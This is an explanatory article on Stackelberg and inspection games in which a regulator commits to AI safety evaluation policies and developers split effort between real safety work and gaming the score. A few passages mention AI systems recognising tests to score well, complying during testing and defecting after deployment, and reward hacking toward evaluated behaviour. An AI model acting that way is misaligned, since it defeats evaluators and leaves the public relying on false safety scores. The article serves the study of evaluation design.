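# Stackelberg games between a regulator and a developer over AI safety evaluation metrics

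## The regulator, the developer and the safety score

A Stackelberg game is a model of two parties who decide in turn. The leader commits to a course of action, and the follower observes it and then does whatever is best for itself. Economists devised the model for competing firms, and others have since applied it to settings such as airport security.

In AI safety, the leader is a regulator that announces how it will evaluate AI systems, and the follower is a developer, a company that builds them. The developer wants a good score, which it can get by making its system safer or by finding ways to raise the score without making it safer. The regulator has to write its rules knowing that the developer will choose whichever option benefits it more.

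### What the regulator sees

A safety evaluation is a fixed procedure for testing whether an AI system behaves dangerously. For example, a regulator worried about chatbots helping people make poisons or break into computer networks might write 1,000 dangerous requests, put them to a chatbot and count how often it refuses. The percentage it refuses is the score, or metric. The evaluation policy is the full rule the regulator announces. It specifies which requests go into the test, how staff grade the answers, and what follows from the result, such as a licence to sell the system if it scores 90 percent or more.

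The regulator would rather know how often the chatbot will help the people who ask it after release, in wordings that nobody at the agency has thought of, but it cannot observe this in advance. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe an AI system's published score as its hidden quality plus a systematic bias, such as that caused by leaked test items, and random noise. The amount of noise depends on the validity of the benchmark (a standard set of test items), which declines over time. An item distinguishes best between systems when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best current systems can do. Once every serious chatbot declines the same 950 of the 1,000 requests, only the other 50 help distinguish between them, and a score of 96 is less informative than it was in the year the test came out. Regulators still rely on such scores. Esposito and Zhang point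 to the EU AI Act and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), whose evaluations depend at some level on benchmark results being valid.

### Two ways to raise it

Suppose the chatbot scores 60 and the developer wants 80. The developer can train the chatbot to recognise a dangerous purpose behind any wording, or remove hazardous material from the training data. Either method makes the chatbot safer and so raises its score. The developer can also train on the regulator's 1,000 requests and close copies of them, or add a filter that looks for the test's typical phrasing. These methods also raise the score, but a person who asks in different words gets the same help as before.

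Gaming is effort that raises the score without making the system safer, though usage varies a little. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) applies "benchmark gaming" to any strategic action that improves a model's place on a leaderboard, but studies only the deliberate inclusion of evaluation datasets in training. Esposito and Zhang note that test items also enter training data by accident, when developers collect text from the web indiscriminately. This inflates scores too, but in a game it counts as measurement error because nobody chose it.

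A short equation holds the two kinds of effort apart:

m = s + λg

Here m is the score, s is safety effort, g is gaming effort, and λ (lambda) is the number of points that one unit of gaming adds to the score. One unit of safety effort adds one point. If λ is 0.5, a developer with s = 70 and g = 20 scores 70 + 10 = 80, and another with s = 40 and g = 80 scores 40 + 40 = 80. The regulator sees the same score for both, although the second developer has put in little more than half the safety effort of the first.

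Whether a developer games the score or works on safety depends on λ and the cost of each. Suppose a unit of safety effort costs $3 million and a unit of gaming costs $1 million. At λ = 0.5, raising the score by one point takes two units of gaming, which cost $2 million, compared with $3 million through real safety, so a developer that cares only about its score will game. The regulator can change this without observing s or g, by replacing its published requests with fresh ones. If λ falls to 0.25 as a result, a point gained by gaming costs $4 million, and the same developer will work on safety instead.

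The equation has no noise, and it assumes that every unit of effort counts the same as the last and that gaming neither helps nor harms safety, although a filter built for the test might also catch a few real requests. It also takes the test as given. Esposito and Zhang likewise separate a firm's investment in genuine quality from its benchmark-specific optimisation, but they add a third kind of effort, which goes into influencing which items the benchmark includes. This lobbying happens before the regulator has committed to anything, and so before the game described here begins.

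### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount how central banks tried to control inflation by targeting measures that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

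Thomas and Uminsky also report a well-documented case from English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they were.

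*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce such a collapse. It uses "regulator" to mean anyone who selects or intervenes on the basis of a metric. All four mechanisms can occur in the test of dangerous requests.

- *Regressional.* A score is partly noise, so the chatbot with the highest score has probably also been lucky, and its true safety will on average be lower than the score suggests. This happens with every imperfect metric, and nobody need have done anything wrong.
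- *Extremal.* The link between score and safety held among the ordinary systems on which the agency tried out its test. At the far end of the scale it may fail. A system capable enough to recognise a test when it meets one could reach 100 for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
- *Causal.* The regulator's own intervention breaks the link. Suppose the agency has noticed that chatbots which give a reason for refusing also tend to be the safe ones, and orders every developer to add reasons. The reasons then appear everywhere and no longer distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.
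- *Adversarial.* Another agent, with goals of its own, causes the collapse. The developer that trains on the test requests belongs here.

A game represents the adversarial variant, because only in that variant does a second decision-maker react to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it further. In what they call Campbell's law, the agent chooses what to select for after seeing which metric the regulator uses. In the "cobra effect", named after a perhaps apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British paid for dead ones, the regulator attaches an incentive to the metric. Formally, the regulator adds its own metric to the agent's goal, and the agent then finds some cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. In the equation above, that cause is g. Before a licence depends on the test, developers have little reason to train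 on it, so g stays near zero and the score appears to measure s accurately. Once a licence depends on the test, developers have a reason to spend money on raising g.

A statistical treatment of Goodhart's law can miss the developer's response to the rule. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, much like m = s + λg, and in most of their analysis they assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. The result then depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If it follows a normal distribution, the measure loses its value only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, picking the top scorers can harm the goal; they suggest that even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal may be unsafe for choosing anything narrower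 than about the top 14 percent. These are real worries for a regulator, but the discrepancy in their model comes from a probability distribution, which past data can help to estimate, whereas a company chooses λg and changes it when the rule changes, so data from before the rule are a poor guide to it.

### The game in words

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. Here the regulator chooses which evaluation policy to announce, and the developer chooses a combination of safety effort and gaming effort. The regulator's payoff rises with the real safety of the system and falls with the cost of testing and of any rewards it gives out. The developer's payoff is the value of the sales or licence that the score brings, minus the cost of both kinds of effort. Both players may gain when a safe system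 reaches the market, so their interests are not strictly opposed.

The developer's best response to a policy is the action that gives it the highest payoff under that policy. In the example with costs, the best response to the published test was gaming, and the best response to the fresh test was safety effort. A regulator that leads well works out the developer's best response to every policy it might announce, then picks the policy whose response it prefers.

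The analysis so far assumes commitment, meaning that the regulator can bind itself to the announced policy even when it would later prefer to deviate. If the pass mark is 90 and a popular chatbot scores 88, the regulator is tempted to approve it because the developer has already spent its money and customers are waiting. A developer that foresees this will respond to the leniency it expects instead of the announced policy, and won't aim for 90.

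One could also model the regulator and the developer as choosing simultaneously, each without seeing the other's choice. The regulator would then treat the developer's level of gaming as fixed and design the best test for that level. This is close to the error behind Goodhart's law: the agency notes that earlier chatbots had not trained on its 1,000 requests, concludes that the score is trustworthy, and publishes the requests. A sequential game accounts for the developer's reaction. It also fits how regulation usually works, since an agency publishes a rule and companies read it before deciding what to spend money on. The fit is imperfect, because a developer cannot adapt its training to a rule that did not exist until training was finished, or to a policy it cannot observe.

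### Where the model comes from

Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader-follower model in a 1934 book on market structure, where it described firms choosing how much to produce. In the 1960s, game theorists working on arms control studied inspection games, in which an inspector with a limited number of inspections faces a party that may cheat. Machine learning researchers later used the same structure. In spam filtering, the filter's designer is the leader, and the followers are spammers who write emails to get past the filter. Since 2016, research on strategic classification has examined how people change their observable features to get a better decision from an algorithm. Papers on AI governance followed from 2021.

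The earliest of these proposals appears in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2021 survey by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues. They observe that owners of machine learning systems, users and regulators often act in sequence, each after seeing the effects of the others' decisions, so a Stackelberg game is a natural model. In their example, a regulator sets limits on privacy loss and on unequal treatment of groups. A company then commissions two builders, who compete for the contract without seeing each other's work, and the regulator checks the winning system and issues fines or rewards. Because the builders choose simultaneously, the example is more complex than a game with one leader and one follower. The survey leaves the formal analysis to future work.

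*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022; online 2023) models the problem as two nested optimisations. When the regulator leads, it chooses rules to minimise the risks from AI, given that the firm will then pick the strategy with the highest return after compliance costs. The framework also allows the firm to lead. Zhang, Yue and Fang present this as the first use of game theory to structure AI governance, although the 2021 survey had made the same suggestion. Their framework includes the order of moves but no gap between score and safety. The technology's level of performance, robustness, privacy and so on enters the regulator's objective directly, so the firm has no score to game.

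*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models two regulators, one for fairness and one for privacy, who announce limits and fine a builder in proportion to how far its system exceeds them. The builder weighs the fines against accuracy, and its only action is choosing which system to release. The privacy regulator's limit is a privacy budget, which caps how much a system may reveal about any individual in its training data, so a lower budget is stricter. In simulations of a gender classifier, the regulators could enforce a budget that was on average 4.0 lower when they specified their demand before the builder moved. This result comes from a simulated game and a single application, but it shows the order of moves making a measurable difference.

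No standard model covers this exact game, in which a regulator commits to an evaluation policy and a developer divides its effort between safety and gaming the evaluation. The closest papers differ in who moves first. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets minimum safety levels, and a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that builds on its technology respond. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the provider of the underlying AI system moves first and its business customers second. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a "principal" commits to an audit strategy against several agents at once.

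The papers also differ on who the follower is and what it games. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), an auditor commits to a policy and the audited party manipulates its reports, but the benchmark specifies no payoffs and computes no equilibrium. In two other papers, the opponent is the AI system rather than the company behind it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets an evaluator against a possibly misaligned AI that may comply during a test and defect after deployment, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) analyses an AI agent that shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that its simulation could accommodate the question of whether disclosure rules such as those in the EU AI Act reduce gaming by developers,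 but does not work through that case.

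## Commitment, best response and the Stackelberg equilibrium

In formal terms, the regulator's problem is one optimisation with another inside it. Let x be the evaluation policy and y the developer's action, such as a combination of safety effort s and gaming effort g. The regulator's payoff is u_R(x, y) and the developer's is u_D(x, y). The inner problem is the developer's. Its best-response set is

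BR(x) = all actions y that make u_D(x, y) as large as possible, given x

and the outer problem is the regulator's:

choose x and y to maximise u_R(x, y), subject to y being in BR(x)

A pair (x, y) that solves the outer problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) calls the leader's payoff at this equilibrium the Stackelberg value. The outer problem includes y as well as x, but the constraint limits y to actions that the developer would choose for its own reasons. If several actions are equally good for the developer, this version of the problem assumes that the developer chooses the one the regulator prefers.

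### Solving the game backwards

The usual way to solve a sequential game is backward induction, working from the last move to the first. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with a small game with abstract moves. The same game can describe a regulator that chooses whether to grade a test leniently or strictly and a developer that chooses whether to invest in safety. In each cell below, the regulator's payoff comes first.

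| | Developer does not invest | Developer invests |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grading | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Strict grading | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Safety investment by the developer raises the regulator's payoff by 2, and strict grading lowers it by 1 whether or not the developer invests. So if both choose at the same time, the regulator grades leniently. The developer foresees this and doesn't invest, and each gets a payoff of 1.

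If the regulator commits first, the developer's best response to lenient grading is not to invest, which gives the regulator a payoff of 1. The best response to strict grading is to invest, which gives the regulator 2. The regulator therefore commits to strict grading, which it would never choose in the simultaneous game. The commitment works only if it is binding, because once the developer has invested, switching to lenient grading would raise the regulator's payoff from 2 to 3.

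In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. When the developer moves second, its strategy is a plan with an action for every policy the regulator might announce, and a Nash equilibrium can rest on a plan that the developer would not carry out. An abstract example in Ohio State University's lecture notes *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* is easy to adapt to this setting. A regulator can keep its old test, which gives it a payoff of 1 and the developer 2, or introduce a new one. Under the new test, the developer can leave the market, which gives both of them 0, or stay, which gives the regulator 2 and the developer 1. Suppose the developer plans to leave if the new test comes in, and the regulator believes it. The regulator keeps the old test, and neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the regulator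 introduced the new test anyway, the developer would stay, because it would get 1 instead of 0.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium without such empty threats. The developer's plan must be a best response to every policy, including those the regulator never announces. Backward induction finds these equilibria. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game in which the regulator moves first. Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists regard commitment to a single action as a different game rather than a new solution concept.

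### An inspection game

Suppose a regulator forbids developers to train on its test items and can inspect their training records with some probability. A developer that violates the rule gains 1 if the regulator does not inspect and loses 4 if the regulator does. The regulator loses 1 whenever it inspects. It loses 10 if it fails to inspect a developer that has violated the rule, because an unsafe system then reaches the public with a good score. If an inspection uncovers a violation, the developer has to correct it, so the regulator loses only the 1 from inspecting.

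| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| Inspection | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |

If the two sides choose simultaneously, no pair of definite actions is stable. A regulator that expects compliance has no reason to inspect, but a developer that expects no inspection violates the rules. A regulator that expects a violation inspects, and a developer that expects an inspection complies. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each side chooses between its actions at random, with specific probabilities.

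Let p be the probability of inspection and q the probability of violation. Violating gives the developer an expected payoff of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p

and complying gives it 0. It is willing to mix only if the two are equal, so p = 0.2. The regulator gets −1 if it inspects and −10q if it does not, and these are equal at q = 0.1. In equilibrium the regulator inspects one time in five, the developer violates one time in ten, and their payoffs are −1 and 0.

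Now suppose the regulator commits to p in advance and the developer knows it. When p is above 0.2, violating has a negative expected payoff, so the developer complies and the regulator gets −p. When p is below 0.2, the developer violates, and the regulator gets −p − 10(1 − p), which is worse than −8. The regulator's best policy is p = 0.2, as long as the developer complies when it is indifferent. The regulator then gets −0.2 instead of −1.

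The regulator inspects as often as before, so the improvement comes entirely from the developer's behaviour. In the simultaneous game, the regulator's loss of 1 consists of 0.2 for inspections and 0.8 for violations that it misses (0.8 × 0.1 × 10). Commitment removes the 0.8. The developer's expected payoff in the simultaneous game is 0 whether or not it violates. But if it never violated, the regulator would have no reason to inspect, and the developer would then gain by violating. A committed regulator keeps inspecting even though it expects the developer to comply. Each inspection adds 1 to its loss and finds nothing, so a regulator free to reconsider would cancel it.

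Researchers on inspection have used this idea for decades. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, call it the "inspector-leadership principle". The inspector tells the inspectee its procedures, and under reasonable assumptions the inspectee then acts legally. A handbook chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), *Inspection games*, treats leadership as a natural part of the theory. The unchanged inspection rate is not specific to the numbers above. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studied an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over time. The committed inspector uses the same random schedule as in the simultaneous game, while the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain.

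### When the developer is indifferent

At p = 0.2 the developer gets 0 whether it complies or violates, and nothing in its own payoffs decides between the two. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent follower breaks the tie for the leader, and a weak one assumes that it breaks the tie against the leader. For the weak version, the regulator evaluates each policy by the worst action in the best-response set:

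choose x to maximise the lowest value of u_R(x, y) among all y in BR(x)

In the inspection game, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium gives the regulator a payoff of −0.2. If the indifferent developer violates instead, the regulator gets 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−10) = −8.2.

A real regulator would inspect a little more often. At p = 0.21, the developer's expected payoff from violating is −0.05, so it strictly prefers to comply, and the regulator gets −0.21. At p = 0.201, the regulator gets −0.201. Under weak tie-breaking, the regulator can get arbitrarily close to −0.2 but can't reach it, because at exactly p = 0.2 the indifferent developer violates. This game therefore has no weak equilibrium. Conitzer's analysis of his own example implies a technical argument for the strong version here. The regulator has a best policy only if the indifferent developer complies, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium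 is p = 0.2 with full compliance.

The more practical argument is that the small adjustment barely lowers the leader's payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in generic games the leader's best attainable payoff is the same under optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking. "Generic" means roughly that the payoffs contain no exact coincidences, as if they had been drawn at random. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, accept this result but show that it covers only the payoff and not the policy that achieves it. They call a strong equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that when both players' payoffs are generic, the leader's best commitment is unique and is either a single action and stable or a mixed strategy and unstable. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's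 loss, are an exception because every strong equilibrium in them is stable.

The drop from −0.2 to −8.2 is typical of random inspection, because the regulator lowers p to save money until the developer is indifferent between complying and violating. Bulinski and colleagues also point out that a policy slightly on the safe side of this tie is still fragile if the follower makes small mistakes. For example, at p = 0.21, a developer that believes the rate is 0.19 will violate, and the regulator gets −8.11.

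One remedy is to plan for a developer that may choose any action within some margin δ (delta) of its best payoff, and to assume that it chooses the one worst for the regulator. In the inspection game, violating falls short of complying by 5p − 1, so the regulator needs 5p − 1 to be greater than δ, or

p > (1 + δ) / 5

For δ = 0.25, the regulator has to inspect slightly more than a quarter of the time. This lowers its payoff by about 0.05 compared with the strong equilibrium, but protects it against a loss of around 8. Such robust policies are hard to compute in larger games, according to Bulinski and colleagues.

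The regulator must also be able to make the adjustment. If it has only enough staff to inspect one time in five, it cannot reach p = 0.21, and the outcome depends on what an indifferent developer does. The same problem arises in security games, in which a defender protects targets against an attacker. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) describes ties as a recurring situation in those games and notes that researchers had commonly used the claim behind the strong Stackelberg equilibrium despite little systematic study of it. Bulinski and colleagues observe that when constraints limit how the defender can deploy its forces, a tiny change in its strategy may not be enough to bring about the response it wants.

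### What commitment is worth

Under strong tie-breaking, a leader who can commit to probabilities never does worse than in the simultaneous game. If the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium of that game, the follower's equilibrium strategy is by definition a best response. The follower will switch to another best response only if the leader likes it at least as much. The leader therefore gets at least its Nash payoff, and a different commitment may give it more.

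Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that in a generic game the leader has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same holds for any correlated equilibrium, where the players act on private recommendations from a shared random device. In games that are not generic, ties can leave the leader with an interval of possible payoffs. The comparison then holds between the sets of payoffs, so a tie broken against the leader can still leave it below its best Nash payoff. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), the published version, adds that most of these conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, which matters for a regulator that faces an industry.

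The advantage of commitment depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, commitment gives no advantage because, as Conitzer explains, the best mixed strategy to commit to is the same as the Nash strategy. In the inspection game, a missed violation hurts the regulator far more than it benefits the developer. Commitment lets the regulator avoid this loss without making the developer worse off, since the developer gets 0 with or without it.

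The guarantee also depends on the leader being able to commit to probabilities. A rock-paper-scissors player who has to show a fixed choice first loses every round, but one who announces only that each option has a probability of one third is no worse off for announcing it. In the inspection game, a regulator restricted to fixed actions can always inspect, for a payoff of −1, or never inspect, for −10. Always inspecting deters the developer, but so does an inspection rate of just over 0.2, and the remaining inspections add no deterrence. According to the abstract of *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), outside degenerate cases, if the leader's optimal commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium. The inspection game has no Nash equilibrium in single actions, so its optimal commitment has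 to be mixed.

Even when committing to a fixed action helps the regulator, committing to a mixed strategy can help it more. In the game of strict and lenient grading, the regulator got 2 by always grading strictly. If it instead commits to grade strictly with probability 0.51, the developer gets 0.51 from investing and 0.49 from not investing, so it still invests. The regulator gets 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49, and its payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability of strict grading falls towards one half.

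For this to work, the developer must know the probability of an inspection but not the outcome of the draw. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from choosing at random which action to commit to. Suppose the regulator draws lots in January, with a 20% chance of an inspection that year, and publishes the result. The developer then complies in inspection years and violates in the others. The regulator's average payoff is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−10) = −8.2, compared with about −0.2 if it keeps the draw private. This example does not address how well a real developer can observe the probability.

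### Computing the equilibrium

One could search for the best mixed strategy by trying many of them, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. For a regulator with ten possible actions and probabilities in whole percentages, there are more than four trillion combinations. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. For each follower action, it computes the highest payoff the leader could get if that action had to be a best response. This requirement is a set of linear inequalities in the leader's probabilities, one for each alternative that the follower must not prefer. The leader's payoff is linear in the same probabilities, so each computation is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. The leader then chooses the strategy with the highest payoff among the results.

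In the inspection game this takes two small programmes:

- For the developer to comply, 1 − 5p must be at most 0, so p is at least 0.2. The regulator maximises −p, and the answer is −0.2 at p = 0.2.
- For the developer to violate, p is at most 0.2. The regulator maximises −10 + 9p, and the answer is −8.2, again at p = 0.2.

The regulator gets −0.2. The method assumes strong tie-breaking, since each programme has the follower take the action in question even when it is only tied for best. As Conitzer notes, no comparably fast method exists for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, so the leader's problem is easier to compute than the simultaneous one.

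The regulator's problem becomes much harder when it does not know the developer's type, such as how much the developer would gain from a violation. Suppose that some developers are as described above, but others would gain 6 from an uninspected violation. The second group's expected payoff from violating is 6 − 10p, so they comply only if p is at least 0.6. A regulator that cannot tell the two groups apart can either inspect everyone with probability 0.6, for a payoff of −0.6, or inspect with probability 0.2 and accept that the second group will violate. If that group's share is k, the lower rate gives the regulator −0.2 − 8k. The higher rate is therefore better when k exceeds 0.05, which means that if more than one developer in twenty belongs to the second group, the regulator does better by inspecting all developers three times as often.

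With two types and two actions, the regulator has to consider four combinations of responses, each with its own linear programme. With twenty types there are more than a million (2²⁰). Some combinations are impossible and can be skipped, but Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the number of types grows.

All of this assumes that the regulator knows each type's payoffs and how common each type is. If it doesn't, it may be able to learn from how developers respond. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) study a leader who meets a series of followers and sees some information about each before committing. For a regulator, this could be a company's size or past record. The leader knows which types exist and what each wants, but learns a follower's type only after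 the round. Earlier work had shown that if the information and the types can follow any pattern, the leader may keep losing at the same rate indefinitely. Balcan and colleagues show that the leader can learn if the link between information and type belongs to a known family of rules that is not too complex, and they define a measure of that complexity. They name AI safety among their motivations, though in their example of testing models for misuse, the leader is the company that deploys a model and the followers are its users.

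Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a leader who does not know the follower's payoffs and a follower who does not see a commitment, but responds to the average of everything the leader has done so far. A leader who wants to try a very different policy must therefore keep it up for many rounds before the average moves. Earlier research had shown that the number of rounds needed to find even an approximately best policy can grow exponentially with the number of follower actions. The leader's payoff also jumps wherever the follower's best response changes, as it does at p = 0.2, so the usual methods of gradual improvement don't work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead look for a policy that no small change would noticeably improve. The number of rounds their algorithm needs to find one grows only polynomially with the number of follower actions, but exponentially with the precision required.

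A regulator may also be able to pay developers. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader commit to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. They give efficient algorithms for some versions of the problem and prove that others are NP-hard. Paying does not always benefit the regulator. Suppose the regulator in the inspection game, with its original single type of developer, promises 1 to any developer that it inspects and finds compliant. It can then lower p from 1/5 to 1/6, but each inspection now costs it 2, so its expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

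## Rewarding a score that the developer can inflate

A regulator can also pay for the score itself, for example with a subsidy for each point. The simplest model of such a policy is illustrative, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than estimated for any real test. It is a special case of a performance-pay model that Gibbons (2001) reviews in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*.

### A payment per point

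The score is again m = s + λg, and the regulator pays b for each point. Safety effort costs the developer s²/2 and gaming costs it g²/2, so each further unit of either costs more than the last. The developer chooses s and g to maximise

b(s + λg) − s²/2 − g²/2

The developer adds each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns. The next unit of safety effort costs s and earns b, so the developer stops at s = b. The next unit of gaming effort costs g and earns λb, so the developer stops at g = λb.

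The regulator values a unit of safety at w. The subsidy only moves money from the public to the developer, so in this version it counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Both kinds of effort, however, use up staff time and computing power. The regulator therefore maximises

ws − s²/2 − g²/2

Putting in the developer's best response turns this into wb − (1 + λ²)b²/2, which is highest at

b = w / (1 + λ²)

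With w = 1 and λ = 1, a regulator that ignores gaming sets the reward at b = 1, the full worth of a unit of safety. The developer puts an effort of 1 into each of safety and gaming, for a score of 2. The surplus is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so society gains nothing from the policy. A regulator that foresees the gaming sets the reward at 0.5. Safety and gaming efforts both fall to 0.5 and the score to 1, but the surplus rises to 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.25. Halving the reward halves the amount of safety but cuts the total cost of effort to a quarter.

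At the regulator's best reward, the score is b(1 + λ²), which equals w whatever λ is. With w = 1:

| λ | Reward b | Safety s | Gaming g | Score m | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.05 |

The score alone does not show how much safety work developers do. If four countries each used one of these four tests, developers in all four would score 1, even though those in the first country would do ten times as much safety work as those in the last.

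A regulator that knows the developer's costs can infer that s = b and work out λ by experiment. If it offers a reward of 1 and the score is 2, then 1 + λ² = 2, so λ = 1. But a developer that expects the regulator to use this result to set the later reward has a reason to game less during the trial, to keep that reward high.

### Why the regulator lowers the reward

In this model, the regulator lowers the reward only because it counts wasted gaming effort as a social loss. If it left out the g²/2 term and maximised ws − s²/2, it would set b = w however easy the test was to game. Gaming does not reduce safety here, since s = b at every value of λ, so a regulator that cared only about the amount of safety would prefer the "naive" reward of 1 to the careful reward of 0.5. The case for the lower reward therefore depends on how much the waste matters, and the engineers and computers a company uses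 to train on test items may cost little compared with the harm an unsafe system could do.

A regulator with a limited budget has a separate reason to pay less, because it pays for the inflated points too. If it maximises the value of safety minus the subsidy, its best reward is w / (2(1 + λ²)). With w = 1, that is 0.5 when the developer cannot game the test (λ = 0) and 0.25 when λ = 1. The regulator could recover the subsidy by charging a fixed licence fee, which would not change the developer's choice of effort, so the original formula would apply again. In Gibbons's version, a fixed salary serves the same purpose by settling how the two sides split the surplus.

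Economists usually attribute weak incentives to noisy measurement. Employers must compensate a risk-averse worker for pay that depends partly on luck, so strong incentives are expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, point out in a footnote that manipulation can take the place of noise. If manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the genuine work the incentive encourages, and with suitable costs the result is exactly the same as with noise. In the standard noisy model, where effort again costs half its square, the best reward is 1 / (1 + rσ²), with r as the worker's risk aversion and σ² as the variance of the noise. The gaming model in the illustration gives the same formula with λ² in place of rσ².

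In Gibbons's general formula, the best reward depends partly on how closely what raises the score matches what the regulator values. The regulator's values are a vector with coordinates (w, 0), because gaming is worth nothing to it, and what raises the score is a vector with coordinates (1, λ). The best reward is the length of the first vector divided by the length of the second, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The angle is 45 degrees at λ = 1 and about 72 degrees at λ = 3, where most of the score that the regulator rewards comes from gaming.

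The economist George Baker showed in 1992 that paying for an imperfect measure distorts effort. Gibbons recounts that Baker later used this model to show that, contrary to a common belief, a measure can correlate closely with the goal and still be a bad one to reward. A division's accounting profits and its company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus tied to profits still encourages managers to neglect the long term. A safety score could have the same defect. If well-funded developers have always done better on both the test and actual safety, past scores will track safety closely, but rewarding the score may still produce mostly gaming.

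### One budget for safety and gaming

So far, the developer's gaming has had no effect on the cost of its safety work. Gibbons notes that this assumption excludes the case in which the two activities compete for attention. They will compete if the same engineers do both before a fixed release date. To model this, let the cost depend on total effort, so that the developer maximises

b(s + λg) − (s + g)²/2

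A unit of either effort now adds the same amount to the cost. The developer earns b per unit of safety work and λb per unit of gaming, so it puts all its effort into whichever earns more. If λ is below 1, it does no gaming and sets s = b. If λ is above 1, it does no safety work and sets g = λb.

With w = 1 and b = 1, a small difference between two tests can eliminate the developer's safety effort. At λ = 0.9, its safety effort is 1, its score is 1 and the surplus is 0.5. At λ = 1.1, its safety effort is 0 and its gaming effort is 1.1, so its score rises to 1.21 while the surplus falls to about −0.6. The regulator's best policy also changes abruptly at λ = 1. Below 1 it should set b = w, as if gaming did not exist, and above 1 it should set b = 0. At exactly λ = 1, the developer is indifferent between safety and gaming, and the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie.

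Most real cases probably lie between separate budgets and a single one. Adding a term ksg, with k between 0 and 1, to the separate costs makes each activity raise the cost of the other. The developer then starts gaming the score when λ exceeds k, and stops safety work when λ reaches 1/k. For k = 0.5, it does some of each when λ is between 0.5 and 2.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find a similar contrast in a statistical model where no player games the metric. They split a metric into the goal and a discrepancy, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang did, but allow the discrepancy to depend on the goal throughout instead of only in a worst case. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, choosing ever higher scores makes the score uninformative among the top candidates, but the goal keeps rising, which they call the benign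 form of Goodhart's law. In another of their examples, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, and choosing the highest scores drives the goal to its minimum. They have to assume this link between discrepancy and goal, whereas in the game with a single budget it arises because effort the developer puts into gaming is no longer available for safety.

### When it is better to pay nothing

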